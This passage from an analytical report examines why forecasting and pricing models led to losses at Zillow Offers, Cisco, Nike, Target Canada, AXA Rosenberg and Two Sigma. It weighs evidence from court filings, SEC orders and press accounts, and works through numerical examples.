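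The researchers' data came from 2013 to 2018, according to an article from Stanford's business school, so they cover at most the first months of Zillow Offers. The data are good evidence that adverse selection affects iBuyers in general, but they cannot show how much it cost Zillow in 2021. One of the researchers, Tomasz Piskorski, wrote for Columbia Business School that a valuation error of just above 5 percent could be enough to make an iBuyer's market share collapse. That threshold comes from the researchers' model of the market, not from Zillow's records.

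The model also suggests that a firm in Zillow's position might want to raise its offers when houses are selling very quickly. An instant sale is then worth less to owners, and those with good houses have little reason to accept a discount. An iBuyer in such a market can pay more or accept a small share of sales, and a small share may not have been enough for Zillow, which had a target of 5,000 homes a month.

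### Were prices unpredictable?

Barton's explanation was that Zillow had been "unable to predict future pricing of homes" accurately enough to make the business safe. There is a sound statistical argument behind it. The forecasting error on a house has two parts, one specific to the house and one that applies to the whole market:

*error on a house = market-wide error + house-specific error*

If the house-specific errors are independent of each other, buying more houses makes them average out. With a typical error of 5 percent per house, the average over 9,680 houses would usually be within about 0.1 percent of zero. But if the firm expects all prices to rise by 4 percent more than they do, it overpays by 4 percent on average however many houses it buys. Expansion therefore gave Zillow no protection against a mistaken view of the market, and it increased the sum at stake. (Adverse selection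 adds to the problem, because the houses a firm ends up with are not a random sample of those it made offers on.)

The market did change in the summer of 2021. Zillow wrote in its Supreme Court petition that house-price growth "dramatically slowed" as the post-pandemic boom faded. A firm that had based its forecasts on the spring's price growth would have paid too much for houses.

Even so, unpredictability is only part of the explanation. Unpredictable prices make forecasts sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but they do not explain why Zillow was buying most heavily just as its offers became too generous, unless the generous offers themselves attracted sellers. Barton's account also omits a detail in the petition. According to Zillow Group, fast-rising prices had earlier led the company to "make adjustments" so that it would not offer owners too little. When the market slowed, those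 adjustments "began to overshoot the mark", and purchase prices ended up above resale prices. By Zillow's own account, then, the error came partly from changes it had made to its pricing in response to the boom.

### Project Ketchup

The investors give a less flattering account of these adjustments. They allege that Zillow began an initiative called Project Ketchup, a pun on "catch up", because rivals were buying more houses. Until then, Zillow had based its offers on an algorithm and the judgment of specialist pricing analysts. Under Project Ketchup, purchasing managers allegedly added overlays of as much as 7 percent across the system. In *Brief in Opposition*, the lead plaintiff, Jaeger (2026), dates the project's start to March 2021 and argues that the overlays, rather than better models, explain why purchases doubled the next quarter. Former Zillow employees supplied information for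 the complaint, so it is more than guesswork, but no defense lawyer has questioned them before a jury.

The size of the overpayment supports the allegation less than it seems to. Zillow said it had overpaid by 5 to 7 percent on average, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington noted that this was about the same as the overlays. But 7 percent was the largest overlay alleged, and the complaint as summarized gives no average. If the typical overlay was 3 percent, something else must have caused the rest of the overpayment. The invented example also shows that the overpayment need not rise with the overlay, since a higher offer changes which owners accept.

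Zillow Group's *Reply Brief for Petitioners*, filed in August 2026, does not deny that the company adjusted prices by hand, but describes the adjustments as a way to keep up with volatile house prices. It maintains that the pricing models had improved, and that Zillow decided only after receiving more data that the improvement was too small to make the business viable. The brief adds that Zillow had never promised perfect forecasts and that analysts had publicly pointed out its errors several times before the closure.

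The two sides agree that people at Zillow changed the algorithm's prices. They disagree about whether the purpose was accuracy or volume, and it could have been both. Suppose that in the spring the model's forecasts were 5 percent too low because prices were rising faster than it assumed. A 7 percent overlay would have made the offers about 2 percent too high, which is a smaller error than the model's. If growth then slowed and the model's forecasts became accurate, every offer would have been 7 percent too high because nobody had removed the overlay.

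It also matters what the managers added the percentage to, and the accounts differ. Jaeger says they added it to the algorithm's estimate of market value, whereas the court's summary says they increased the offer price. With prices rising by 1.5 percent a month, a house gains about 6 percent in four months, so adding 7 percent to its current value might have been a crude but defensible forecast. Adding 7 percent to a price that already included expected growth would have been an overpayment from the start.

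The timing of the losses fits overlays combined with a slowing market better than overlays alone. If the overlays began in March, they applied to thousands of homes that Zillow bought in the second quarter, yet Zillow attributed the $304 million write-down to homes bought in the third quarter. The most likely reason is that rising prices offset the overlays on the earlier purchases. If so, the first resales would have made the overlays look harmless for several months, giving managers little reason to withdraw them.

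### The renovation backlog

The investors claim that under Project Ketchup, Zillow also cut the amount of renovation work it ordered on each house and the rates it paid. Many contractors then took on less of its work or refused new projects, so houses piled up unrenovated. Zillow gave almost the reverse explanation, saying it had reduced the scope of renovations because contractors were scarce. In its October announcement, Zillow blamed "a labor- and supply-constrained economy".

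Both explanations are plausible, and a firm that pays contractors less when they are scarce would make its own shortage worse. Zillow clearly had a backlog. It reported that its Homes segment had third-quarter revenue of $1.2 billion, below its forecast of $1.45 billion, mainly because it could not renovate and resell houses fast enough. At its average sale price that quarter, the shortfall was equivalent to nearly 700 homes.

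The backlog of houses waiting for contractors probably did not cause most of the write-down. A delay adds interest, tax and maintenance costs, and it exposes the firm to any fall in prices. But if prices were still rising, only more slowly, a house would have been worth slightly more after an extra two months. A house that Zillow had bought at a sensible price would then have become a little less profitable, but it would not have needed a large write-down.

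The backlog may have done more damage by delaying evidence of whether Zillow was overpaying. Zillow could check whether an offer had been too high when it resold the home. In the third quarter it bought more than three homes for every one it sold, so it was committing to new purchases much faster than it was getting evidence about its prices. Houses awaiting repairs provided no evidence of what buyers would pay. Zillow could have estimated their value from other sales nearby, but it would have had to rely on the same kind of model that had helped to set the offers.

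On October 18, Zillow attributed the pause to renovations and capacity, but on November 2 it attributed the closure chiefly to forecasting. Jaeger alleges that the company was already planning to close the business when it announced the pause. The later statement deserves more weight because it came with a write-down that only a pricing problem could explain.

### Opendoor and Offerpad

Zillow's competitors were buying houses in the same boom, so comparing them with Zillow is a way to test Barton's explanation. Opendoor, the largest iBuyer, expanded almost as abruptly as Zillow. It reported buying 8,494 homes in the second quarter of 2021 and 15,181 in the third, when it sold 5,988. Offerpad, a smaller firm, bought about 2,750 in the third quarter and sold about 1,670. In that quarter, Zillow bought 3.2 homes for every one it sold, Opendoor 2.5 and Offerpad 1.6.

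Opendoor then slowed its buying but still bought 9,639 homes in the fourth quarter. It sold 9,794 that quarter, many of which it must have acquired in the summer, at a gross profit of about 7 percent of revenue. If home prices had been impossible to forecast in the summer of 2021, Opendoor should have lost heavily on similar purchases. Its results suggest that a firm could buy rapidly that summer and still resell for more than it had paid.

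The comparison is limited because the firms bought different houses in different cities, and gross profit leaves out much of the cost of running the business. Opendoor had also been buying homes since 2014, four years longer than Zillow. Its better results could have come from more accurate models, better control of renovations or more caution about raising offers, and the figures do not separate these explanations.

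Opendoor also had heavy losses in 2022, when mortgage rates rose sharply and house prices in many of its markets fell. It lost $928 million in the third quarter, including a $573 million write-down on its houses, and about $1.4 billion over the year. Offerpad lost about $149 million in 2022. Redfin, a property broker, closed its smaller home-buying service the same year.

These losses lend some support to Barton's claim that continuing to expand Zillow Offers would make the company's earnings and balance sheet too volatile. A year after he said this, the market leader suffered a larger quarterly loss than Zillow ever had. If Zillow had reached its target of 5,000 homes a month and kept it up into 2022, it could have lost far more than $881 million. Barton's account therefore justifies leaving the business better than it explains Zillow's losses in 2021, when Opendoor did much better in the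 same market.

Piskorski wrote that his research had anticipated Zillow's exit, and his co-author Amit Seru told Stanford that the failure had not surprised him. Their claim to foresight is reasonable, because they published the first version of their working paper in December 2020, when Zillow was still expanding. But the weakness they identified was a permanent one. An iBuyer must price houses quickly, so it has less information about them. Buchak and colleagues estimated that even an iBuyer with perfect technology would handle no more than about 20 percent of sales. This helps to explain why Zillow's margins were thin and its target ambitious, but not why the losses came when they did.

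### How much of the loss the algorithm explains

By a rough calculation, overlays could account for anywhere from none to more than four-fifths of the $304 million write-down. This assumes that Zillow paid an average of $400,000 for each of the 9,680 homes it bought in the third quarter. If every price included a 7 percent overlay, the overlays came to about $253 million. If the average overlay was 3 percent, they came to about $113 million, or just over a third of the write-down. If managers had already withdrawn the overlays by July, their share was zero.

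This calculation treats the overlay as a surcharge on houses that Zillow would have bought anyway. Without the overlay, many owners would have refused the lower offer, and Zillow would have avoided the whole loss on their houses. The overlays could therefore have contributed more to the losses than the surcharge alone.

The algorithm's own errors, adverse selection and the costs of delay together explain at most the part of the loss that the overlays do not. Barton's figure for the pricing error, up to 7 percent in some instances, does not show how much of the error was the algorithm's, because comparing purchase prices with resale prices measures the combined error of the model and any human adjustment. Separating the two would require the algorithm's price, the overlay, the final offer and the resale price for each house. Zillow presumably had all four, but it has not published them.

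The algorithm probably deserves a minority of the blame if the investors are right about the overlays, and a larger share if Zillow is right that the overlays were modest corrections for a fast-moving market. Either way, managers chose how many houses to buy. A firm that knew its forecasts were uncertain could have bought fewer until it had resold more of the earlier ones. At the third quarter's rate of sales, the 6,648 homes that Zillow added to its stock would have taken more than six months to sell. A hard limit on unsold houses, lower than any Zillow may have had, would have contained the loss whether the error came from the model, the managers or the market.

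## Why did forecasting systems leave firms with stock they could not sell?

A wrong demand forecast becomes expensive when a firm has ordered goods months ahead and cannot cancel them. Cisco bought parts in 2000 for a boom that ended within months, and took a $2.25 billion charge for the surplus. Nike's new planning system ordered too many of some shoes and too few of others. Target's Canadian business relied on faulty product data and on sales forecasts suited to established stores, and its warehouses filled up while its shelves were often empty. Of the three, the software itself seems to have caused much of the damage only at Nike.

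### From forecast to purchase

A manufacturer has to order parts before it knows what customers will buy. It forecasts sales over the lead time, which is the wait between ordering parts and receiving them. It then adds safety stock, a reserve in case demand is higher than forecast or a delivery is late. A common formula for the total, counting units on hand and on order, is:

*stock = weekly demand × weeks of lead time + safety factor × typical weekly error × √(weeks of lead time)*

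Suppose a firm sells 100 units a week, its weekly forecasts are typically wrong by 20 units, and it uses a safety factor of 1.65, which covers demand about 95 percent of the time. It needs 466 units for a lead time of four weeks and 1,732 for a lead time of 16 weeks. If sales then drop by 30 percent, the firm has 186 units left at the end of the four-week lead time, less than three weeks' supply at the new rate. At the end of the 16-week lead time it has 612 left, or almost nine weeks' supply.

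Long lead times are normal in electronics. The finance magazine CFO cited a 1999 study of large US chipmakers in which chips took an average of 117 days to get from the factory to the customer.

The square root in the safety stock formula is valid only if weekly forecast errors are independent and partly cancel. In a slump the errors are not independent and do not cancel, as with Zillow's house prices. Safety stock then makes the problem worse, because the firm has added a reserve to a forecast that was already too high.

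In the last step, a firm makes commitments to suppliers based on the forecast, so it may have to pay for goods it has not yet received. Cisco relied on outside manufacturers and, to shorten lead times, let some of them buy parts according to criteria it had set. Cisco's *Form 10-Q for the Quarter Ended January 26, 2002* (2002) reported that the company might have to buy about $800 million of inventory under such agreements, even after a year of cutting back.

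### How much should a firm stock?

For goods that a firm can order only once, the standard stocking rule weighs two costs. The underage cost is the profit the firm loses on each unit it is short. The overage cost is what it loses on each unit left over. The firm should order up to the level of demand at which:

*probability that demand is at or below this level = underage cost ÷ (underage cost + overage cost)*

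If a customer wants the last unit ordered, the firm gains the underage cost, and if nobody does, it loses the overage cost. The firm should keep adding units until the expected gain no longer exceeds the expected loss.

If a product costs 60, sells for 100 and fetches 10 as scrap, the firm loses 40 in profit on each sale it misses (the underage cost) and 50 on each unit it can't sell (the overage cost). The underage cost is 40/90, or 44 percent, of the two combined, so the firm should order slightly less than the middle of its forecast range. If demand follows a bell curve centered on 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the best order is about 97.

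Now suppose that customers want exactly 100 units, but each orders the same goods from two distributors, so the manufacturer records demand of 200. It buys 200 units, earns 4,000 on the 100 it sells and loses 5,000 on the 100 left over, for a net loss of 1,000. With an accurate count, it would have made a profit of 4,000. The stocking rule hardly helps, because with a forecast of 200 and the same spread, it lowers the order only to 197.

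Cisco had good reason to hold more stock than it expected to need. Cisco's *Exhibit 13* (2001), part of its annual report, gives a gross margin on products of 64.9 percent for the year to July 2000, so equipment that sold for $100 cost about $35 to make. Even if unsold equipment were worthless, the most profitable stock level would have had a 65 percent chance of meeting all demand. That chance would have been higher if customers who waited too long went to a competitor for good. But with a forecast error of 20 percent, a 65 percent chance justifies only about 8 percent more stock than expected demand, and Cisco's stock grew far more than that.

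### Cisco buys parts for a boom

Cisco's annual sales rose from $69 million in 1990 to nearly $19 billion in 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cisco's Slump Kills Off Some High-Tech Myths*. Its managers got unusually fast information about the business, because Cisco took most of its orders through its website and boasted that it could close its books every day. But its sales had never fallen from one quarter to the next, so a forecast based on its own history included no example of a slump.

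Cisco's excess stock began partly with a forecast that was too low. Mike Moone, a former vice president, told the Los Angeles Times that Cisco had expected orders to drop in late 1999 as customers prepared for the Year 2000 computer bug. Demand grew instead, some customers waited months for equipment, and Cisco overcompensated. Viranjit Madan, a former engineer, said the company gave up just-in-time supply, in which parts arrive shortly before the factory needs them, and built up stock.

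The figures in Cisco's *Form 10-Q for the Quarter Ended January 27, 2001* (2001) show what it bought.

| | July 29, 2000 | January 27, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $145 million | $941 million |
| Work in process | $472 million | $902 million |
| Finished goods | $496 million | $610 million |
| Demonstration systems | $119 million | $80 million |
| Total inventory | $1,232 million | $2,533 million |
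| Inventory financing for suppliers (a separate asset) | $25 million | $645 million |

Cisco's inventory doubled in six months, while its sales rose only 3.5 percent from the first of those two quarters to the second. Finished equipment made up less than a tenth of the increase, and raw materials about three-fifths. Cisco attributed the build-up to new products, purchases to secure parts with long lead times, and weakening demand. It was also financing inventory at its suppliers, so its reported inventory understates how much it had committed in anticipation of future sales.

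Cisco's orders then fell. In November 2000 they were more than 70 percent higher than a year earlier, and within a few months they were 30 percent lower, according to the results that Cisco (2001) announced on May 8. Sales fell 30 percent, from $6.75 billion in the previous quarter to $4.73 billion in the quarter to April 28, 2001.

Cisco's sales that quarter were only 4 percent lower than in the same quarter of 2000, so a company that had stocked up for a repeat of the previous year would have had a modest surplus. Cisco had so much left over because it had stocked up for growth.

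Cisco saw the surplus before it announced the charge. In March it warned, in its filing for the quarter that ended in January, that inventory was "higher than our current sales forecasts" and might become obsolete. The warning came too late to save much, because Cisco already owned most of the surplus or had promised to buy it. Its cash flow statements show that building inventory used about $1.6 billion of cash in the six months to January and less than $0.1 billion in the following three months.

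### Did customers order the same goods twice?

Many accounts of the Cisco case attribute the forecasting error to duplicate orders. When equipment was scarce, customers allegedly ordered the same goods from several distributors, planning to keep whichever arrived first and cancel the rest. Cisco saw the combined orders as they came in, but its planners could not tell from the real-time data which were genuine.

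Duplicate orders distort a forecast both during a shortage and after it ends. Suppose customers always need 100 units a month. During a shortage they order each unit twice, so recorded orders rise to 200. When supply improves, they cancel the 100 duplicates. If they also place their usual 100 new orders that month, net orders fall to zero, even though customers still need 100 units.

Erica Plambeck of Stanford and Mor Armony of New York University studied duplicate orders with a model of one manufacturer and two distributors, which the trade publication MHL News described. They used data on orders, cancellations, stock and waiting times to estimate the true rate of demand, how long customers will wait before canceling, and how often they order twice. A manufacturer that ignores duplicates counts the extra orders as demand. It also counts their cancellation as sales lost to delay, which makes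 customers look less patient than they are.

In the stocking rule, the first mistake raises the demand forecast and the second raises the underage cost. Both usually lead the firm to build too much. In one of the researchers' examples, the manufacturer built 20 percent more capacity than it should have, though in other circumstances the errors could leave it with too little.

Plambeck believed that Cisco would have lost much less if its managers had recognized the double orders. Her model does not establish this. She called it "stylized and stripped down to teach a lesson", and it contains no estimate of how many duplicate orders Cisco received.

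The direct testimony is also weak. Ian Bell, a former middle manager at Cisco, told the Los Angeles Times that some customers had been "double- and triple-ordering products", but he left in 1999, before the worst of the shortages. The Register's *Oracle didn't help Cisco see the precipice* repeated a claim, which it called hearsay, by an unnamed Dell executive that Cisco's salespeople and partners sometimes entered one order three times without the system detecting it. That would have been a fault in Cisco's software, whereas even correct software would miss duplicate orders that customers placed with several distributors.

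Cisco's own figures are better evidence of duplicate orders. Annual growth in bookings fell from about 70% to −30%, while annual growth in sales fell from about 55% to −4%. Duplicate orders would make bookings swing more than sales, but so would customers who stopped ordering in advance once deliveries became faster, or who used up equipment they already had. The difference therefore does not show how many orders were duplicates.

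Buyers inflated orders further up the supply chain as well. Karen Peterson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CFO magazine that equipment makers exaggerated their needs to get priority from suppliers, sometimes asking for 200 percent more than they expected to use. Flextronics, which made products for Cisco and several of its competitors, saw its inventory grow from $470 million to $1.7 billion during 2000. It was in a position to notice that its customers' combined orders were implausibly large, but its head of procurement said contract manufacturers had generally not warned their clients about such things.

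### Commitments and the growth plan

The fall in Cisco's sales could explain the size of its surplus even without duplicate orders. If the company had committed to buying parts six months ahead and expected sales to stay at $6.75 billion a quarter, its sales over the next two quarters would have fallen short of that forecast by a total of about $4.5 billion. Cost of sales had been about 38 percent of revenue, so the unneeded goods would have cost about $1.7 billion. If Cisco had planned for growth of 10 percent a quarter, they would have cost $2.5 billion.

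These estimates are high because cost of sales includes wages and overheads that a firm does not buy six months ahead. They still show that a plan for moderate growth, combined with long commitments, could produce a charge of roughly the right size. Duplicate orders may partly explain why Cisco expected the growth.

The commitments therefore probably did the most damage at Cisco, followed by the growth plan. With four-week commitments, the same forecasts would have left Cisco with a small fraction of the surplus. The forecasting model is harder to blame. Chambers, the chief executive, told analysts that Cisco had never built models for a fall on this scale, but few forecasters would have predicted one. Even without a forecast, managers could have worked out how much unsold stock they would own if sales fell by a third.

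Firms made long commitments to protect themselves against shortages. Kevin O'Marah, of the research firm AMR, told CFO magazine that locking up scarce components was "a reasonable way to think" after a decade of repeated shortages. If Cisco had been more cautious, it might have lost sales in 2000 to competitors who had parts. IBM kept its inventories flat through the slump, updated its 90-day forecast every week and used the same components in many products, but its sales were also roughly flat, which made planning much easier.

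### Why the reported losses differ

Press accounts give figures from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion for the same charge. The $2.5 billion figure is Cisco's advance estimate of April 16, 2001. *Cisco Warning Sobers Street* (Nerney, 2001) repeated it the next day, and the Los Angeles Times used it before the results came out in May. The lower figures are rounded from the $2.249 billion that Cisco recorded.

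The estimated charge may have fallen because Cisco decided to write down less of its stock. In April it expected about $1.6 billion of inventory after the charge, but the balance sheet in May showed $1.9 billion. The difference is close to the drop in the charge.

CNN Money's *Cisco's profit slides* (2001) mistakenly described the $187 million adjustment in the following quarter as a further charge, when it was a reduction. Subtracting it from the original charge gives a total of about $2.06 billion, whereas adding it, as the article implied, gives almost $2.4 billion. Cisco's inventory provision for the whole year was higher still, at $2.77 billion, because it included ordinary write-downs.

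### What became of the stock

A year after the charge, Cisco had scrapped almost half of the stock it covered. The table uses figures from Cisco's *Form 10-Q* for the quarter ended April 27, 2002. The last column shows how much of the charge turned out to be unnecessary.

| What happened | Amount of the original charge | Later recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco scrapped the stock | $1,077 million | None |
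| Cisco settled purchase commitments | $502 million | $232 million |
| Cisco used the stock after all | $444 million | $444 million |
| Cisco sold the stock | $153 million | $23 million |
| Still in reserve | $73 million | Not yet known |
| Total | $2,249 million | $699 million |

Cisco sold only about 7 percent of the surplus directly and used another 20 percent, presumably in equipment it later sold. After these recoveries, the surplus had cost Cisco about $1.55 billion, roughly 70 percent of the charge it had announced. This is the best estimate of the loss, but it excludes storage and handling costs.

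After failing to foresee the slump, Cisco wrote down its surplus stock based on a demand forecast that proved too pessimistic. It said in its 2001 annual report that it did not expect to use the surplus. But over the next nine months, during the slump, it used about $395 million of the stock, nearly a quarter of what remained in the reserve.

Recoveries like these also inflate later profits. According to Cisco's *Exhibit 13.1* (2004), stock keeps its lower value permanently once the company has written it down. In the earlier example, a firm that buys a unit for 60 and writes it down to 10 records a loss of 50. If it later sells the unit for 100, it records a profit of 90, although it has made only 40 overall. An investor who looked only at the period of the sale would think the business had become much more profitable.

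### How Cisco changed its forecasting

Cisco later named the write-off as one reason for rebuilding its planning. Kevin Harrington, an executive in its supply chain organization, described the new process in *Seeing the Future in Value Chain Management* (2010), an article for INFORMS, a society of operations researchers. The company had decided that the models in standard planning software could not handle its changing demand and varied products. Its analysts began testing several forecasting methods on each product line's data, then combined the statistical forecast with the views of staff in sales, marketing and finance.

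Testing several methods guards against relying on one bad model, but every method will fail if the data contain duplicate orders. The consensus step could catch some duplicates, because a salesperson may know that a customer has ordered twice. It could also make a forecast worse, because sales staff in 2000 would probably have expected demand to be as high as the data indicated.

Harrington reported that Cisco cut its inventory without any write-offs during the worst of the downturn after the 2008 financial crisis. This is encouraging, but he was describing his own organization's work, and managers who remembered 2001 might have ordered less even without better forecasts.

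A firm can also reduce the amount it loses when a forecast is wrong. The chipmaker Altera wrote down $115 million of inventory in 2001 and then began to hold its mainstream chips unfinished, packaging and testing them only after customers confirmed their orders. The unfinished chips had cost less and could go into more than one product. This lowers the overage cost in the stocking rule, even if the forecasts are no better than before.

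### Nike and i2

Software from i2 Technologies cut Altera's weekly production planning cycle from ten days to one. Nike also bought planning software from i2, but in February 2001 it told investors that sales for the quarter would be about $100 million lower than planned, partly because the new system had left it with too many of some shoes and too few of others.

The $100 million was a shortfall in sales, so it is not comparable with Cisco's write-down, and it was only about 1 percent of Nike's annual revenue. Cisco overestimated total demand, whereas Nike ordered the wrong mix of shoes. A forecast can be right about the total number of shoes and still lose a firm money, because a surplus of one model does not satisfy customers who want another.

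Christopher Koch reported in the magazine *CIO* in 2004 that the software was slow, connected poorly with Nike's older systems, and generated orders for thousands too many Air Garnett shoes and too few Air Jordans. The supplier said that Nike had customized the software heavily and had not followed its advice on how to introduce it. Both accounts may be accurate, since heavy customization can make software slow and unreliable.

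Either way, the main failure seems to have been poor change control when Nike introduced the system. Nike's retailers ordered most of their shoes about six months ahead, so Nike could have compared the software's proposed production of each model with the orders already received. This would probably have exposed the largest errors. According to Koch, Nike later moved its short- and medium-range shoe planning to another system that relied more on actual orders and less on a predictive algorithm.

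That solution suited Nike because its retailers' advance orders were fairly firm. It would have been risky for Cisco in 2000, when customers could place an order with several distributors and cancel it later.

### Target Canada

Target, the US retailer, opened its first Canadian stores in March 2013 and announced in January 2015 that it would close all 133 of its stores there. It expected to record a pre-tax loss of about $5.4 billion for the quarter. Unsold stock can account for only part of that loss, which covered the cost of abandoning the whole business, including its investment in stores.

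The fullest account of the ordering problems is Joe Castaldo's 2016 article in *Canadian Business*, based largely on interviews with former employees. They know how the work was done, but they also have reason to blame colleagues or headquarters, and their evidence is weaker than a regulator's findings from company records.

Castaldo's sources described a rush to enter details of tens of thousands of products into a new system before the stores opened. Staff entered dimensions in the wrong units or order and left out codes required for shipping. When the company checked, only about 30 percent of the data was correct, compared with 98 or 99 percent in its US operation. Size errors matter because the software uses a product's dimensions to work out how many units fit in a truck or on a shelf.

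Target's forecasting software needed years of sales history, and the company had none in Canada. Buyers relied instead on projections from US headquarters that treated the new stores much like established American ones. Goods that sold more slowly than projected filled the warehouses, which made it harder to find and ship the goods the stores needed.

Some analysts also switched off automatic reordering to improve their own results. The company judged analysts partly by the percentage of their products that were in stock, and they discovered that a product no longer counted as missing once its reordering was off. Suppose an analyst manages 1,000 products and 200 are out of stock, which gives a score of 80 percent. If the analyst turns off reordering for 150 of the missing products, the report covers only 850 products, of which 800 are in stock, and the score rises to 94 percent. No more products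 are in stock than before, and the system will no longer reorder the 150 missing ones.

This override was more harmful than an ordinary wrong order because a manager reading the report would have seen an improvement while the stores got worse. Counting every product a store was supposed to carry, whatever its reorder setting, would have removed the incentive for the override.

Target Canada's growth plan probably did the most damage, followed closely by its data errors. Target opened 124 stores in its first year, so every mistake in the product data affected a national chain almost at once. If it had started with a few stores, its staff could have corrected the data and replaced the American projections with a few months of Canadian sales data before ordering stock for the rest.

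## What happens when people inside the firm know the model is wrong?

In June 2009 an employee at AXA Rosenberg, a fund manager in California, found that the firm's stock-selection model failed to account for much of the risk it was meant to control. The firm's chairman told him and his colleagues to keep quiet. At Two Sigma, a hedge fund manager in New York, staff warned that too many people could alter live trading models, and the firm took four years to deal with the problem. Clients of the two firms lost a combined total of about $382 million.

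Knight's staff did not read the e-mails that might have warned them. At AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma, people recognized a fault and reported it, and from then on better detection would not have helped. Nobody noticed AXA Rosenberg's error for the first two years, so only the last few months of its losses came after the report. At Two Sigma the warning came before any of the losses, and acting on it could have prevented most of them.

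### Decimals and percentages

AXA Rosenberg's model weighed the return it expected from shares against two kinds of risk. Specific risk affects one company, as when a product fails. Common factor risk affects many shares at once, such as those in the oil industry or in one country. Like the house-specific errors in Zillow's forecasts, specific risks largely cancel out in a large portfolio, but common factor risks do not, so clients depended on the model to limit them.

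In April 2007 the firm began using a new risk model. Two programmers wrote the code that connected it to the Optimizer, the component that recommended a portfolio. According to the SEC, some parts of the risk model sent figures as decimals and others as percentages, and the code failed to convert the decimals. A risk of 5 percent could arrive as 0.05 and be treated as 0.05 percent.

The SEC did not publish the Optimizer's formula, but a textbook version shows how much difference this can make:

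*score = expected extra return − 0.1 × (specific risk² + common factor risk²)*

Suppose the Optimizer has to choose between two portfolios. The figures are invented, and the returns and risks are in percent.

| | Spread across industries | Concentrated in banks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected extra return | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Specific risk | 3 | 3 |
| Common factor risk | 1 | 5 |
| Score with correct units | 1.0 | −0.9 |
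| Score with common factor risk left in decimals | 1.1 | 1.6 |

With the correct units, the Optimizer ranks the portfolio spread across industries above the one full of bank shares. The error reverses that ranking. The formula squares each risk, so a figure 100 times too small produces a penalty 10,000 times too small.

Clients complained that they had too much money in certain industries, which is what this error would cause. But this was during the financial crisis, so market volatility was an easy explanation to believe. The firm had run simulations before introducing the new risk model, but nobody independent had checked the two programmers' code. A simple test would have been to raise one industry's risk tenfold. The Optimizer should then have sold that industry's shares, but because of the error it would have sold few or none.

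A concentrated portfolio can also do well by luck, so the error did not hurt everyone. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy the firm hired, estimated each portfolio's extra exposure month by month and what that exposure had cost. It found losses in 608 of 1,421 portfolios, averaging about $357,000 each. The total of $216.8 million is an estimate because nobody could observe what the portfolios would have earned without the error.

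### The order to keep quiet

The employee found the error while comparing the 2007 risk model with its planned replacement. He presented it at a meeting in late June 2009 and proposed in an e-mail that the firm fix it immediately. A senior official refused. The SEC did not name him in its February 2011 order against the firm, but its *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), published that September, identified him as the firm's co-founder and chairman, who had also written the original model. Rosenberg wanted to leave the error until the replacement was ready, and he told the others not to mention it to anyone. When the employee asked whether the global chief investment officer should know, Rosenberg said no.

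Waiting can be reasonable, because a hurried change to a live model may introduce a new fault, and in this case a replacement was on its way. But whether to wait depends on how much the error will cost in the meantime. Rosenberg neither estimated that cost nor asked for an estimate, and his order to keep quiet made it harder for anyone else to work it out.

Meanwhile, a London team that reported to the chief investment officer had been testing the model since at least the beginning of 2009 because of the clients' complaints. By August the team was close to finding the same error, and in early September some of the employees who knew about the error admitted it. On September 24 the investment committee approved a change that repaired the model for US-managed portfolios, although some members did not know they were approving a repair. At a board meeting in early October, a director asked about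 the model's poor performance, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The firm repaired the remaining portfolios by early November.

The global chief executive learned of the error only in late November, when an employee "felt compelled to inform him". The firm then investigated and took legal advice until mid-March 2010. SEC examiners, who had announced their visit in advance, arrived on March 31, and the firm told them about the error at the end of that day. It told clients on April 15, more than nine months after the discovery. The examination probably forced the firm to disclose the error, though the firm may have been about to do so anyway.

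Some of the SEC's evidence came from a senior executive who had argued for telling the chief executive. The SEC (2012) took no action against him, citing his cooperation, his limited role and his retirement from the industry. He had an interest in presenting his conduct favorably, although the SEC noted that he had offered his help without conditions.

### What the silence cost

At the average rate of about $7 million a month, clients lost roughly $20 million to $30 million because the error stayed in place from late June until the repairs. The true figure could be quite different, because it depended on how particular industries performed in those months. When the SEC announced the charges against Rosenberg, it said his delay had caused additional losses but did not estimate them.

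By this estimate, more than four-fifths of the loss occurred before anyone found the error. An independent check of the code in 2007 would have saved clients far more than prompt action in 2009.

The silence also harmed clients in ways the loss figure does not include. In July 2009 the firm told a client that market volatility explained its poor results. In August it told a mutual fund that the model's controls on common factor risk were working. Clients who heard this could not make an informed decision about whether to leave, and the firm went on earning fees from those who stayed.

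### Two Sigma's unlocked database

Two Sigma used computer models to forecast the prices of shares and other investments, and it traded on those forecasts. Numerical settings called parameters governed how each model turned data into a forecast. The firm approved models before release, but it kept some of their parameters in a database to which many employees had unrestricted access, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). Anyone with that access could change an approved model without a new review.

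Two Sigma took four years to act on its staff's warning. The SEC's order is from January 2025, so the warning must have come by early 2021. In November 2021, according to the SEC's later complaint, researcher Jian Wu began making unauthorized changes. The staff who gave the warning knew that someone could create a faulty model unnoticed, but they did not know of any such model.

The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. He allegedly told the firm that these models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them effectively copy those of other Two Sigma models.

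A copied forecast can harm a firm even if it is accurate, because the firm counts the same opinion twice. Suppose the firm bets $10 million on each of two models, and each bet typically gains or loses $1 million a month. If the models are independent, their results partly cancel and the combined swing is about $1.4 million (the square root of 1² + 1²). If one is a copy of the other, the swing is $2 million, which is over 40 percent more risk than the firm thinks it is taking. AXA Rosenberg's error similarly hid how much a portfolio depended on a single thing going right.

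Wu's changes cost some clients about $165 million and gave others more than $400 million in unintended gains, according to *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint*, a note on the January order by the law firm Carlton Fields. The gains did not make up for the losses, because a manager owes a duty to each client and cannot offset one client's loss with another's gain. The gains may also have delayed discovery of the changes, since people are less likely to investigate a fund that is doing better than expected.

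The copying showed up in the forecasts in 2023, when employees noticed that Wu's models were more closely correlated with other models than expected, as Jonathan Stempel reported for Reuters. The firm began an investigation, and Wu then allegedly made further unauthorized changes to hide the earlier ones. If so, he could still alter live models after his colleagues had become suspicious.

### The charges against Wu

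Two Sigma settled with the SEC in January 2025 for $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying wrongdoing. The SEC sued Wu on September 11 of that year. Criminal charges of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering followed the same day, according to *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

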